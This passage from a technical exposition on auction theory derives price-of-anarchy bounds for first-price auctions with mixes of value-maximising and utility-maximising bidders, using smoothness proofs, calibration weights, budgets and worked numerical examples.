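$$v\Big(1 - \frac{p}{v}\Big) = v - p \ge v - R(b).$$

If $p$ is above $v$, the gain is 0 and the right side is negative. The auction is therefore $(1, 1)$-smooth for $t = 0$.

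No pair is better than this one. If nobody else bids, the bidder gains at most $v$, so $\lambda_0$ can't exceed 1. If a rival bids just above $v$, the bidder can't win without breaking its constraint, so $\mu_0$ can't be less than $\lambda_0$. The bidder can also achieve any smaller pair $(\mu, \mu)$ by bidding 0 with probability $1 - \mu$ and using the uniform bid otherwise.

**Bidders who mind paying.** For $t > 0$, the uniform bid gives way to one with density

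$$\frac{\mu}{v - tx} \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le \gamma v.$$

Winning with a bid of $x$ gains $v - tx$, which cancels the denominator. If the highest rival bid $p$ is within the range, the expected gain is

$$\int_p^{\gamma v} (v - tx)\cdot\frac{\mu}{v - tx}\,dx = \mu\gamma v - \mu p \ge \mu\gamma v - \mu R(b).$$

If $p$ is above the range, the bidder gains nothing and the right side is at most 0. The pair is therefore $\lambda_t = \mu\gamma$ and $\mu_t = \mu$.

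The probabilities must add up to 1, and this determines $\gamma$:

$$\int_0^{\gamma v} \frac{\mu}{v-tx}\,dx = \frac{\mu}{t}\ln\frac{1}{1-t\gamma} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = \frac{1 - e^{-t/\mu}}{t}.$$

Hence

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\mu}{t}\big(1 - e^{-t/\mu}\big).$$

With $t = \mu = 1$, this is the random bid that shows an ordinary first-price auction to be $(1-1/e, 1)$-smooth.

**The lower limit on $\mu$.** A smaller $\mu$ lowers the density, so the bids have to spread over a wider range. To respect the ROI constraint, the highest bid $\gamma v$ can't exceed $v$. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the condition $\gamma \le 1$ becomes

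$$\mu \ge \frac{t}{-\ln(1-t)}.$$

With $t = 1/2$, for example, $\mu$ must be at least 0.72. At $\mu = 1/2$, the highest bid would be about $1.26v$, which would break the constraint, even though winning at that price would still gain the bidder about $0.37v$ because the bidder gives payments only half weight. When $t = 1$, the only lower limit is $\mu > 0$, because $\gamma = 1 - e^{-1/\mu}$ is always below 1. As $t$ falls to 0, the limit rises to 1 and the bid becomes the uniform one.

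| Sensitivity $t$ | $\mu_t$ | $\lambda_t$ | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $v$ |
| 1/2 | 0.721 | 0.721 | $v$ |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.787 | $0.79v$ |
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.457 | $0.84v$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | $0.63v$ |

The better of the two pairs for $t = 1$ depends on the highest rival bid, $p$. If the item is worth 10 to a utility maximiser, the pair with $\mu = 1$ guarantees a gain of at least $6.32 - p$, and the pair with $\mu = 0.543$ guarantees at least $4.57 - 0.543p$. The second guarantee is better once $p$ exceeds about 3.8, which may happen in a mixture because value maximisers like Vera may bid high for items they hardly want.

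### The extension theorem

The extension theorem turns these single-auction pairs into a bound for many simultaneous first-price auctions. The bound applies to every coarse correlated equilibrium when bidders have fractionally subadditive valuations. The proof gives each payment sensitivity $t$ a weight $\delta_t$ between 0 and 1.

**Step 1: split each bidder's value.** Write $\delta$ for the weight of bidder $i$, whose sensitivity is $t_i$. We leave a share $\delta$ of the bidder's value as it is, and use the ROI constraint to replace the rest with payments:

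$$\begin{aligned}
V_i &= \delta V_i + (1-\delta)V_i \\
&\ge \delta V_i + (1-\delta)P_i \\
&= \delta G_i + \big(1 - \delta(1-t_i)\big)P_i.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line uses $V_i = G_i + t_iP_i$. The second line requires $\delta \le 1$, because otherwise the inequality would reverse.

The second step extends the switches to many auctions. We fix an optimal allocation and replace each bidder's valuation with an additive one that agrees with it on the items the bidder gets in that allocation, as in the proof for utility maximisers. Each bidder then considers switching to its smoothness bid in the auctions for those items and to 0 in the others, drawing each bid independently.

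This switch meets the ROI constraint. No bid exceeds the additive value of its item, so the total payment is at most the additive value of the items won, which is at most their true value. The equilibrium condition therefore applies, so $G_i$ is at least the gain from switching.

Let $O_t$ be the total value that bidders with sensitivity $t$ get in the optimal allocation, and let $R_t$ be the expected revenue at equilibrium from the auctions they should win. Adding up the smoothness inequalities for those auctions gives

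$$\sum_{i:\,t_i = t} G_i \ge \lambda_t O_t - \mu_t R_t.$$

**Step 3: add up all the bidders.** Combining the first two steps,

$$W \ge \sum_t \delta_t\big(\lambda_t O_t - \mu_t R_t\big) + \sum_i \big(1 - \delta_{t_i}(1-t_i)\big)P_i.$$

The amounts $R_t$ add up to total revenue $R$, and so do the payments $P_i$. But $R_t$ is the revenue from the auctions that bidders with sensitivity $t$ should win, and they may not be the ones who pay it. With Vera and Uma, $R_1 = 6$ although Uma pays nothing. We therefore use the smallest $\delta_t\lambda_t$ for the optimum and the least favourable coefficients for the revenue:

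$$W \ge \min_t(\delta_t\lambda_t)\cdot\mathrm{OPT} + \Big[1 - \max_t(\delta_t\mu_t) - \max_t\big(\delta_t(1-t)\big)\Big]R.$$

**Step 4: choose the weights.** We don't know how large revenue is, so we choose weights that keep the square bracket from being negative:

$$\max_t(\delta_t\mu_t) + \max_t\big(\delta_t(1-t)\big) \le 1.$$

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues call weights that satisfy this condition a calibration vector. With such weights we can drop the revenue term, and the price of anarchy is at most

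$$\frac{1}{\min_t(\delta_t\lambda_t)}.$$

The calibration condition has two separate maxima because any bidder may win any auction. Suppose a bidder with sensitivity $s$ pays one dollar for an item that a bidder with sensitivity $t$ should have won. That dollar enters the sum in step 3 with coefficient $1 - \delta_t\mu_t - \delta_s(1-s)$. The condition ensures that this coefficient is nonnegative for every $s$ and $t$.

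The proof assumes nothing about the bidders' behaviour except that they meet their ROI constraints and wouldn't gain from these particular switches. It therefore also covers repeated play in which bidders meet their constraints on average and have low regret, measured by their own gains. The switches never break the constraint, so a learner can measure its regret against them without knowing what the others will bid.

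### How to choose the weights

Small enough weights always satisfy the calibration condition, but they give a poor bound. Only the smallest of the products $\delta_t\lambda_t$ counts, so making any other product larger uses up room in the condition without improving the bound. One of the best choices therefore makes all the products equal. If $\delta_t = c/\lambda_t$, the requirement that no weight exceed 1 becomes $c \le \lambda_t$ for every $t$, and the calibration condition becomes

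$$c\left(\max_t\frac{\mu_t}{\lambda_t} + \max_t\frac{1-t}{\lambda_t}\right) \le 1.$$

Taking the largest $c$ that meets both requirements gives a price of anarchy of at most

$$\max\left\{\max_t\frac{1}{\lambda_t},\;\; \max_t\frac{\mu_t}{\lambda_t} + \max_t\frac{1-t}{\lambda_t}\right\}.$$

The weights no longer appear in the problem, so we only need to choose a value of $\mu_t$ for each payment sensitivity in the auction.

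If all the bidders are utility maximisers, the formula reduces to $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$, the bound for ordinary smooth mechanisms. This is lowest at $\mu = 1$, where $\lambda = 1 - 1/e$, so the bound is still $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$. If all the bidders are value maximisers, the pair $(1,1)$ gives $1 + 1 = 2$, the same bound that the direct proof gives.

### A mix of value and utility maximisers

Now suppose both kinds of bidder take part. The value maximisers have the pair $(1,1)$. Write $(\lambda, \mu)$ for the utility maximisers' pair, where $\lambda = \mu(1-e^{-1/\mu})$. Since $\lambda$ is less than both $\mu$ and 1, the bound becomes

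$$\max\left\{\frac1\lambda,\;\; \frac{\mu}{\lambda} + 1\right\}.$$

The first term falls as $\mu$ increases, and the second rises.

| $\mu$ | $\lambda$ | $1/\lambda$ | $\mu/\lambda + 1$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.367 | 2.72 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| 0.543 | 0.457 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

The best bound is where the two terms are equal, which requires $\lambda + \mu = 1$, or

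$$\mu\big(2 - e^{-1/\mu}\big) = 1.$$

The solution is $\mu \approx 0.543$ and $\lambda \approx 0.457$, so the price of anarchy is at most $1/\lambda \approx 2.19$. The pair that is best for utility maximisers alone, which has $\mu = 1$, would give a bound of 2.58.

The corresponding weights are $\delta_0 = 0.457$ for value maximisers and $\delta_1 = 1$ for utility maximisers. Both products $\delta_t\lambda_t$ are then 0.457. In the calibration condition, the first maximum comes from the utility maximisers and the second from the value maximisers:

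$$\max(0.457,\; 0.543) + \max(0.457,\; 0) = 0.543 + 0.457 = 1.$$

The condition holds with equality, so there is no room to increase the weights.

Applied to Vera and Uma, step 1 leaves 45.7% of Vera's value of 11 as it is and replaces the other 54.3% with the same share of her payment of 6. This gives

$$11 \ge 0.457\cdot 11 + 0.543\cdot 6 \approx 8.29.$$

Uma gets nothing and pays nothing, so both sides are 0 for her. In step 2, Vera's gain of 11 is at least the 10 that she should get from slot B, where revenue is 0. Uma's gain of 0 is at least $0.457\cdot 6 - 0.543\cdot 6 \approx -0.52$. Adding everything up,

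$$11 \ge 0.457\cdot 10 + \big(0.457\cdot 6 - 0.543\cdot 6\big) + 0.543\cdot 6 = 0.457\cdot 16 \approx 7.31.$$

The last term comes from the share of Vera's value that the proof replaced with payments, and it cancels the revenue that Uma's inequality subtracts. The actual liquid welfare is well above the guarantee of 7.31, partly because the proof counts only 45.7% of the value that Vera gets from slot B.

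### What a common weight would cost

Separate weights help because utility maximisers don't need the ROI constraint to account for their payments. Their gain plus their payment equals their value, so $1 - t = 0$ and they add nothing to the second maximum. They can have a weight of 1 if $\mu$ is small enough. Value maximisers need a lower weight because part of their value has to offset payments they make in other bidders' auctions.

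Suppose we gave both groups the same weight $\delta$, with the pair $(\mu,\mu)$ for value maximisers and the same $\mu$ for utility maximisers. The calibration condition would be $\delta\mu + \delta \le 1$, so the largest possible weight is $1/(1+\mu)$ and the bound is

$$\frac{1+\mu}{\mu\,(1-e^{-1/\mu})}.$$

The minimum is about 3.15, at $\mu \approx 0.87$, where the common weight is about 0.53. The proof therefore discards nearly half of what the equilibrium condition guarantees for utility maximisers.

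Deng and colleagues had already met both numbers in their earlier analysis of mixed equilibria with additive valuations. They considered a bidder who should win an item worth $v$ and wins it with probability $x$. If the bidder doesn't find it worthwhile to bid more, rival bids must often be high. Deng and colleagues proved that the other bidders then pay at least

$$(1 - x + x\ln x)\,v$$

for the item on average. At $x = 1/2$, for example, they pay at least $0.15v$. This inequality holds for both kinds of bidder, and using it for all of them gives the bound of 3.15. Deng and colleagues got 2.19 by keeping it for utility maximisers and using the full-value switch for value maximisers.

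The smoothness pairs for utility maximisers correspond to tangent lines of this curve. If the others pay $D$ on average, the tangent at $x = e^{-1/\mu}$ gives the inequality

$$xv + \mu D \ge \mu\big(1 - e^{-1/\mu}\big)\,v,$$

whose right side is $\lambda v$. With $\mu = 0.543$, the line touches the curve at $x \approx 0.16$. The smoothness proof replaces the curve with this one line and still reaches 2.19.

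The proof by Deng and colleagues relies on each bidder choosing a best response to rivals who bid independently. A smoothness proof requires neither condition, so it extends the bound to coarse correlated equilibria and to fractionally subadditive valuations. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, have since derived the same bound for utility maximisers with budgets. They use a linear program whose variables are a few averages for each bidder, such as its expected payment.

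## How much welfare can each mix of bidders lose?

The bound of 2.19 is for auctions with both value maximisers and utility maximisers. Other populations have better guarantees, down to 1.58. The guarantee depends on the smallest and largest payment sensitivity among the bidders. The bounds below are for simultaneous first-price auctions without budgets or reserve prices. Like the 2.19 bound, they cover coarse correlated equilibria and fractionally subadditive valuations.

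### One parameter for each payment sensitivity

To get the best bound from the extension theorem, we choose the smoothness parameters $\mu_t$, one for each payment sensitivity $t$, so as to minimise

$$\max\left\{\max_t\frac{1}{\lambda_t},\;\; \max_t\frac{\mu_t}{\lambda_t} + \max_t\frac{1-t}{\lambda_t}\right\},$$

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues call this problem a price-of-anarchy-revealing program.

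The trade-off is easier to see in terms of the top bid in each bidder's switch, $\gamma_t v$, which can't exceed the bidder's value $v$. Rewriting the earlier formulas in terms of $\gamma_t$ gives

$$\frac{\mu_t}{\lambda_t} = \frac{1}{\gamma_t}, \qquad \frac{1}{\lambda_t} = \frac{-\ln(1-t\gamma_t)}{t\gamma_t}.$$

For value maximisers, who bid up to their full value, both ratios are 1.

A higher top bid lowers the first ratio, because rivals must pay more to keep the bidder from winning. But it raises the second ratio, because a bidder who minds paying gains little by winning at a high price. For a utility maximiser, the second ratio grows without limit as the top bid approaches $v$.

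### When all bidders have the same sensitivity

With a single $t$, the bound is the larger of $1/\lambda$ and $(\mu + 1 - t)/\lambda$. As the top bid rises, the first term rises and the second falls, so the bound is smallest where they are equal, at $\mu = t$. The top bid is then $(1-1/e)v/t$, or about $0.632v/t$.

The ROI constraint allows this bid only if $t$ is at least $1 - 1/e \approx 0.632$. For any such $t$, $\lambda$ is $1 - 1/e$ and the bound is $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$, the same as for utility maximisers. For example, bidders with $t = 0.7$ give payments 30% less weight than utility maximisers do, but the guarantee is no worse. In the proof, they bid up to $0.90v$ instead of $0.63v$.

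For smaller $t$, the two terms can't meet, and the best we can do is let the bidder bid up to $v$. Then $\mu = \lambda = t/(-\ln(1-t))$, the second term is the larger one, and the bound is

$$1 + \frac{1-t}{\lambda} = 1 - \frac{(1-t)\ln(1-t)}{t}.$$

At $t = 1/2$, for instance, $\lambda = \mu = 0.5/\ln 2 \approx 0.721$. The first term is $1/0.721 \approx 1.39$ and the second is $(0.721 + 0.5)/0.721 \approx 1.69$, so the bound is 1.69.

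| Common sensitivity $t$ | Bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 |
| 0.632 to 1 | 1.58 |

These numbers also apply to advertisers who maximise profit but require a minimum return. If they all require $r$ dollars of value per dollar spent, rescaling gives them a payment sensitivity of $1/r$. The bound is 1.58 for required returns of up to \$1.58 and 1.69 for \$2, and it approaches 2 as the required return grows.

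Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that 1.58 is exact for every common $t$ of at least 0.632, even in a single auction. We can see this by adapting the example of Alice and Carl, in which a mediator tells both to make the same random bid on an item worth 1 to Alice and nothing to Carl. Let the bid be at most $x$ with probability $\frac{1}{e(1-tx)}$. As before, Carl wins when the bid is 0, which happens 37% of the time, and Alice wins otherwise. Her expected gain is $1/e$, and no fixed bid would earn her more.

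For a common $t$ strictly between 0 and 0.632, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give no matching lower bound. At $t = 1/2$, the bids in this example still form an equilibrium. Alice sometimes pays more than the item is worth to her, but on average she pays 0.53 for a value of 0.63, which satisfies her ROI constraint. The exact ratio at $t = 1/2$ is therefore between 1.58 and 1.69.

### High and low sensitivities

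When sensitivities differ, the three maxima in the program can come from different bidders. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues reduce the problem to one number, a cut-off $\omega$ that is below 1 and at most the largest sensitivity $t_{\max}$.

- Bidders with $t \ge \omega$ form the high group, which resembles utility maximisers. They bid up to $\omega v/t$, so they all have the same $\lambda = \omega/(-\ln(1-\omega))$.
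- Bidders with $t < \omega$ form the low group, which resembles value maximisers. They bid up to their full value, and their $\lambda_t$ is larger.

The largest $1/\lambda_t$ then comes from the high group, and the largest $\mu_t/\lambda_t$ is $t_{\max}/\omega$. The largest $(1-t)/\lambda_t$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 if there are value maximisers. So the price of anarchy is at most

$$\max\left\{\frac{-\ln(1-\omega)}{\omega},\;\; \frac{t_{\max}}{\omega} + 1\right\}.$$

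Suppose the sensitivities are 0, 0.3 and 0.75. With $\omega = 0.5$, the most sensitive bidders bid at most two thirds of their value, and the bound is $\max\{1.39, 2.5\} = 2.5$. Raising $\omega$ to 0.75 lets them bid up to their full value, and the bound falls to $\max\{1.85, 2\} = 2$.

The second term can't go below 2, which it reaches at $\omega = t_{\max}$. The bound is therefore 2 whenever the first term is also at most 2 at that point, or

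$$-\ln(1-t_{\max}) \le 2t_{\max}.$$

This holds for $t_{\max}$ up to about 0.797. Above that, the best $\omega$ is the one that makes the two terms equal, so that $-\ln(1-\omega) = t_{\max} + \omega$. To write down the solution we need the Lambert function $W$, where $W(z)$ is the number $w \ge -1$ that satisfies $we^w = z$. The solution is $\omega = 1 + W(-e^{-t_{\max}-1})$, and the bound is

$$1 + \frac{t_{\max}}{1 + W(-e^{-t_{\max}-1})}.$$

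| Largest sensitivity $t_{\max}$ | Cut-off $\omega$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.797 | $t_{\max}$ | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.810 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.821 | 2.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.832 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 2.19 |

The threshold comes from the weights in the extension theorem. A bound of 2 requires $\delta_t\lambda_t \ge 1/2$ for every sensitivity $t$, and no weight $\delta_t$ can exceed 1, so $\lambda_t$ must be at least 1/2. A bidder with $t = 0.75$ can bid up to its full value and still have $\lambda_t = 0.54$. At $t = 0.9$, the same range of bids would give $\lambda_t = 0.39$, because a bidder who wins at a price near $v$ gains only a tenth of $v$. Bidders this sensitive have to bid less than their full value, and a rival can then outbid them for less than the item is worth to them.

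### Why a mix can be worse than either group alone

Welfare can fall by a factor of 2 when all bidders are value maximisers and by a factor of 1.58 when all are utility maximisers, but by a factor of 2.19 when both types are present. Deng and colleagues give two small examples that show how mixing the types increases the loss.

In the first, both bidders are value maximisers. Vera values slot B at 100 and Victor values slot A at 99, and neither values the other slot. Vera gets slot B for free and bids 100 on slot A. Victor can't outbid her without paying more than 99, which would break his ROI constraint. Vera already has all the value she can get, and her payment of 100 is within her constraint, so this is an equilibrium. The total value is 100 and the optimum is 199, so the ratio is nearly 2.

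Now replace Victor with Uma, a utility maximiser who values slot A at 100. Reduce Vera's value for slot B to about 54.9. Vera again gets slot B for free, but on slot A she bids at random, so that her bid is at most $b$ with probability

$$\frac{15.9}{100 - b} \quad \text{for } 0 \le b \le 84.1.$$

Like the worst-case rival in a single first-price auction, Vera bids so that Uma gets the same expected utility (15.9) from every bid in this range, so bidding 0 is a best response for Uma. Ties go to the bidder with the higher value, so Uma wins when Vera also bids 0, which happens 15.9% of the time. Vera pays 54.9 on average for slot A, which equals the value of slot B to her.

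The total value is $15.9 + 54.9 = 70.8$, and the optimum is 154.9. The ratio is 2.19.

The worst case needs one bidder who is willing to waste money and another who is easy to outbid. To keep slot A from Victor, Vera has to spend about one dollar for each dollar of value she destroys. Against Uma, she spends 54.9 on average and destroys 84.1 of value, because Uma wants to make a profit and gives up well before the price reaches her value. Another utility maximiser wouldn't shut Uma out this way, because it would never pay for a slot it didn't want.

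The second example also works if Uma has a sensitivity $t$ below 1. The denominator in Vera's random bid becomes $100 - tb$, and the other numbers change to match. With $t = 0.9$, she bids up to 91.2 and slot B is worth 57.0 to her, which gives a ratio of 2.10. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that a mix of value maximisers and bidders with sensitivity $t$ can reach the upper bound for every $t$. For $t$ up to 0.797, the value maximisers alone account for the full loss of 2. The bound in the table is therefore exact when value maximisers are present, even for mixed equilibria and additive valuations.

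### The earlier proof

Christopher Liaw, Aranyak Mehta and Andres Perlroth showed that value maximisers lose at most a factor of 2 in welfare when no bidder randomises. Deng and colleagues later proved the bounds of 2 and 2.19 for mixed equilibria.

For the mix, Deng and colleagues keep track of four quantities:

- $A$ is the total value that value maximisers receive.
- $B$ is the value that utility maximisers receive from slots they should win.
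- $C$ is the total payment for slots that value maximisers should win.
- $D$ is the payment for slots that utility maximisers should win, made by anyone other than the bidder who should win the slot.

They first show that total value is at least

$$B + \max\{A,\; C + D\}.$$

Value maximisers receive $A$, which is at least what they pay. Utility maximisers who win other bidders' slots also get at least what they pay for them. These payments add up to $C + D$, since they include every payment except those that utility maximisers make for their own slots.

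Let $V_1$ be the optimal value of the slots that value maximisers should win, and $V_2$ that of the slots that utility maximisers should win. The full-value switch for value maximisers gives $A + C \ge V_1$. If utility maximisers get a fraction $x$ of $V_2$, then $B = xV_2$, and the tradeoff between winning and rival payments gives

$$D \ge (1 - x + x\ln x)\,V_2.$$

It remains to find the lowest total value that these inequalities allow. At the minimum, value maximisers win all their own slots for free, so $A = V_1$ and $C = 0$. They spend the entire value of those slots on shutting out utility maximisers, so $D = V_1$. The ratio of optimal to equilibrium value is then

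$$\frac{2 - x + x\ln x}{1 + x\ln x},$$

which is largest at $x \approx 0.159$, where it equals 2.19. Vera and Uma's equilibrium has exactly this form, with $V_1 = 54.9$ and $V_2 = 100$.

Each inequality in this proof belongs to one of the two groups, so a third sensitivity would need its own terms and a new minimisation. In the smoothness proof, a third sensitivity adds one more $\mu_t$ to the program. The newer proof also shows that coordinated bids and diminishing returns can't make the worst case worse when value maximisers are present. This isn't true when all bidders are utility maximisers. With additive valuations, they lose no welfare in a mixed equilibrium but can lose up to a factor of 1.58 in a coarse correlated one.

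Deng and colleagues also compare their results with earlier ones for second-price auctions, where the worst case is 2 both for value maximisers alone and for the mix, provided that nobody uses dominated bids. First-price auctions are therefore slightly less efficient than second-price auctions in the worst case for a mixed population.

### Mixes without value maximisers

If every bidder minds paying to some extent, the guarantee improves. In *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that if the smallest sensitivity $t_{\min}$ is at least about 0.741, the price of anarchy is at most

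$$\frac{1}{t_{\min}\big(1 - e^{-1/t_{\min}}\big)}.$$

This bound is about 1.82 at $t_{\min} = 0.741$ and falls to 1.58 at $t_{\min} = 1$. Profit-maximising advertisers who all require a return of at most \$1.35 per dollar therefore lose at most a factor of 1.82 in welfare, however much their requirements differ within that limit.

The proof uses the cut-off $\omega = 1 - e^{-1/t_{\min}}$ and puts every bidder in the high group. That requires $\omega \le t_{\min}$, which is true only from 0.741 upwards. By the choice of $\omega$, $-\ln(1-\omega) = 1/t_{\min}$, so the first term of the program is $1/(t_{\min}\omega)$. Since $t_{\max} \le 1$, the second term is at most

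$$\frac{1}{\omega}\left(1 + \frac{1-t_{\min}}{t_{\min}}\right) = \frac{1}{t_{\min}\,\omega},$$

so both terms give the same bound.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe 0.741 as a second threshold, but it only marks where this formula starts to apply. The program's best value improves gradually as soon as $t_{\min}$ rises above 0. To find it, note that only the lowest top bid, as a fraction of value, affects the largest $\mu_t/\lambda_t$. Letting other bidders go higher just raises their $1/\lambda_t$, so in one of the best solutions everyone stops at the same fraction $\gamma$ of their value. The bound becomes

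$$\max\left\{\frac{-\ln(1-t_{\max}\gamma)}{t_{\max}\gamma},\;\; \frac1\gamma + (1-t_{\min})\,\frac{-\ln(1-t_{\min}\gamma)}{t_{\min}\gamma}\right\},$$

and we only have to choose $\gamma$. When the most sensitive bidders are utility maximisers, this gives the following values.

| Smallest sensitivity $t_{\min}$ | Formula above | Best value of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | does not apply | 2.19 |
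| 0.25 | does not apply | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | does not apply | 1.92 |
| 0.741 | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give no matching lower bounds for mixes without value maximisers. The example of Vera and Uma fails if Vera minds paying at all, because she would then stop bidding on a slot that is worth nothing to her. Alice and Carl's equilibrium is still an equilibrium because Carl never pays, so the loss can still reach 1.58. The worst case for sensitivities from 0.8 to 1 is therefore between 1.58 and 1.72.

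## What do budgets and reserve prices change?

Budgets can increase the loss even when nobody is a value maximiser. Sellers can reduce the loss with reserve prices, the lowest prices at which they will sell, but only if every item still sells.

### Winning more than the budget

A bidder with budget $B_i$ can't pay more than $B_i$ on average, and liquid welfare counts its value only up to $B_i$.

Suppose Bea and Uma are both utility maximisers. Bea values slots A and B at 10 each and has a budget of 10. Uma has no budget limit, values slot A at 6 and doesn't want slot B. Bea gets slot B for free. Both bid 6 on slot A, and the tie goes to Bea. She gains 4 from slot A, so she wouldn't give it up, and Uma can't win it at a profit. This is therefore a pure equilibrium.

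Bea's two slots are worth 20 to her, but her budget caps her contribution to liquid welfare at 10, and slot B alone would be enough to reach that cap. Giving slot A to Uma would raise liquid welfare from 10 to 16, a ratio of 1.6. If Bea had no budget, the same outcome would be optimal, because she values slot A more than Uma does.

If Uma's value for slot A rises towards 10 and both bid that value, the ratio approaches 2. Their payment sensitivities don't change this, because Bea still gains from slot A and Uma can't outbid her without breaking her own ROI constraint. With budgets, the price of anarchy for mixed equilibria is therefore at least 2 for every set of sensitivities, as Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved.

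### Replacing the budgets

For the upper bound, they turn an auction with budgets into one without. The new auction depends on the equilibrium they want to analyse.

1. Cap each bidder's valuation at its budget, so that a set of items $S$ is worth $\min(v_i(S), B_i)$.
2. If a bidder's expected value at the equilibrium exceeds its budget, change its payment sensitivity to 0. Leave the other sensitivities alone.
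3. Remove the budgets.

In the example, Bea's capped values are 10 for slot A, 10 for slot B and still only 10 for both. The second slot adds nothing, so her additive valuation has become a submodular one. She also becomes a value maximiser, because her value of 20 exceeds her budget, while Uma remains a utility maximiser. Two bidders with the same objective and additive valuations have turned into a mixed population with submodular valuations. The proof therefore needs an extension theorem that allows both. (Capping a fractionally subadditive valuation always leaves it fractionally subadditive.)

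Step 2 is necessary because the capped Bea would not behave like the real one. As a utility maximiser with capped values, she would gain $10 - 6 = 4$ now and 10 if she gave up slot A, so she would do so, whereas as a value maximiser she already has the most she can get.

The same reasoning works for any bidder whose value exceeds its budget. Its counted value is $B_i$, which is at least its payment and at least the capped value from any switch. For every other bidder, the real gain at equilibrium is at least the real gain from an affordable switch, and capping can only lower the gain counted for the switch. The smoothness switches are affordable because a bidder who makes one never pays more than the capped value of what it wins. The optimum also stays the same because the planner already counted capped values.

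The bound with budgets is therefore the budget-free bound with 0 added to the list of sensitivities. If all bidders have the same sensitivity, the bounds are as follows.

| Common sensitivity $t$ | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.58 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.19 |

The bounds with budgets are exact for coarse correlated equilibria, so budgets make the worst case strictly worse for every common $t$ above 0.

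Two utility maximisers can lose a factor of 2.19. Suppose Bea and Uma both value slot A at 100. Bea also values slot B at 54.9, which is her budget, and gets it for free. A mediator draws a bid from the distribution that Vera used against Uma earlier and tells both to make that bid on slot A. Uma wins when the bid is 0, which happens 15.9% of the time, and Bea wins otherwise. Any fixed bid on slot A would earn either of them at most 15.9. Uma already earns that much, and Bea earns $84.1 - 54.9 = 29.2$. Liquid welfare is $54.9 + 15.9 = 70.8$, while the optimum is 154.9.

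This equilibrium needs the mediator, because Bea would lower her bids if Uma always bid 0. Vera was willing to bid high while Uma bid 0 because payments didn't matter to Vera. For mixed equilibria without value maximisers, nobody has closed the gap between the lower bound of 2 and the upper bound, which is 2.19 for utility maximisers. Both bounds are 2 when the largest sensitivity is at most 0.797.

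### An older guarantee of 1.58

Syrgkanis and Tardos had already proved a bound of 1.58 for utility maximisers with budgets, but it compares the optimal liquid welfare with the bidders' full value at equilibrium, so it doesn't limit the loss of liquid welfare. In the first example, the full value is 20 and the optimal liquid welfare is 16, so the equilibrium does better than the optimum by this measure.

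Yossi Azar and colleagues used a stricter measure, which caps a bidder's value in each realised outcome rather than on average. By that measure, the loss in simultaneous first-price auctions has no upper limit.

### Multi-unit auctions and other formats

Governments sell bonds and carbon permits in auctions of many identical units. Depending on the format, winners pay their own bids or pay the highest losing bid for every unit they win. Kroll's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *On the Efficiency of Hybrid Objective Multi-Unit Auctions*, extends type-dependent smoothness to both formats for bidders who value each additional unit less than the last. The thesis also shows that pure equilibria exist in both formats, even when bidders have budgets.

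Kroll and colleagues later found a shorter way to handle budgets when all bidders are utility maximisers. If the deviation used in the smoothness argument might cost a bidder too much, the bidder makes it only some of the time and otherwise stays out, so that its average payment fits the budget.

Let $L_i$ be bidder $i$'s liquid value at equilibrium and $P_i$ its payment. A bidder whose value reaches its budget already has at least the liquid value that the planner would give it. The smoothness inequality covers the others. For formats where winners pay their own bids, adding everyone up gives

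$$\mathrm{OPT} \le \sum_{\text{budget reached}} L_i + \sum_{\text{others}} \frac{L_i - P_i}{\lambda} + \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\sum_i P_i.$$

Since $P_i \le L_i$, the price of anarchy is at most

$$\max\left\{\frac1\lambda,\; \frac\mu\lambda + 1\right\}.$$

Without budgets, the "+1" disappears, leaving the formula for a mix of value and utility maximisers. It again gives 2.19 for first-price auctions. Similar arguments for other payment rules give these exact bounds for coarse correlated equilibria.

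| Format, with utility maximisers | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous first-price, fractionally subadditive | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| Simultaneous all-pay, subadditive | 2 | 3 |
| Simultaneous second-price | 2 | 2 |
| Generalised second-price | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Multi-unit, winners pay their bids | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| Multi-unit, winners pay the highest losing bid | 2.19 | 2.19 |

The bounds for the second-price formats and for the last row assume that bidders don't overbid on average. In the multi-unit auctions, each bidder names one price and a quantity. The best earlier bound for uniform prices was 3.15, for bidders without budgets.

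### One multiplier for all bids

An advertiser may take part in millions of auctions a day. Many bidding programs therefore choose a single multiplier $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and bid $\alpha$ times the advertiser's value in every auction.

This restriction can reduce welfare among utility maximisers. Suppose Dana values slot B at 100, which nobody else wants, and slot A at 20. Erik and Finn value only slot A, at 10 each, and both bid 10. With separate bids, Dana would win slot A for slightly more than 10. To win both slots with one multiplier, she would have to bid half her value on each, leaving her a utility of 60. She therefore prefers to bid 0 and get slot B for free. Slot A goes to Erik or Finn, and welfare is 110 instead of 120.

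If Finn leaves, there is no pure equilibrium. While Dana bids 0, Erik wants to lower his bid. Once he bids less than 3.33, Dana does better by raising her multiplier and taking both slots, and then Erik wants to outbid her.

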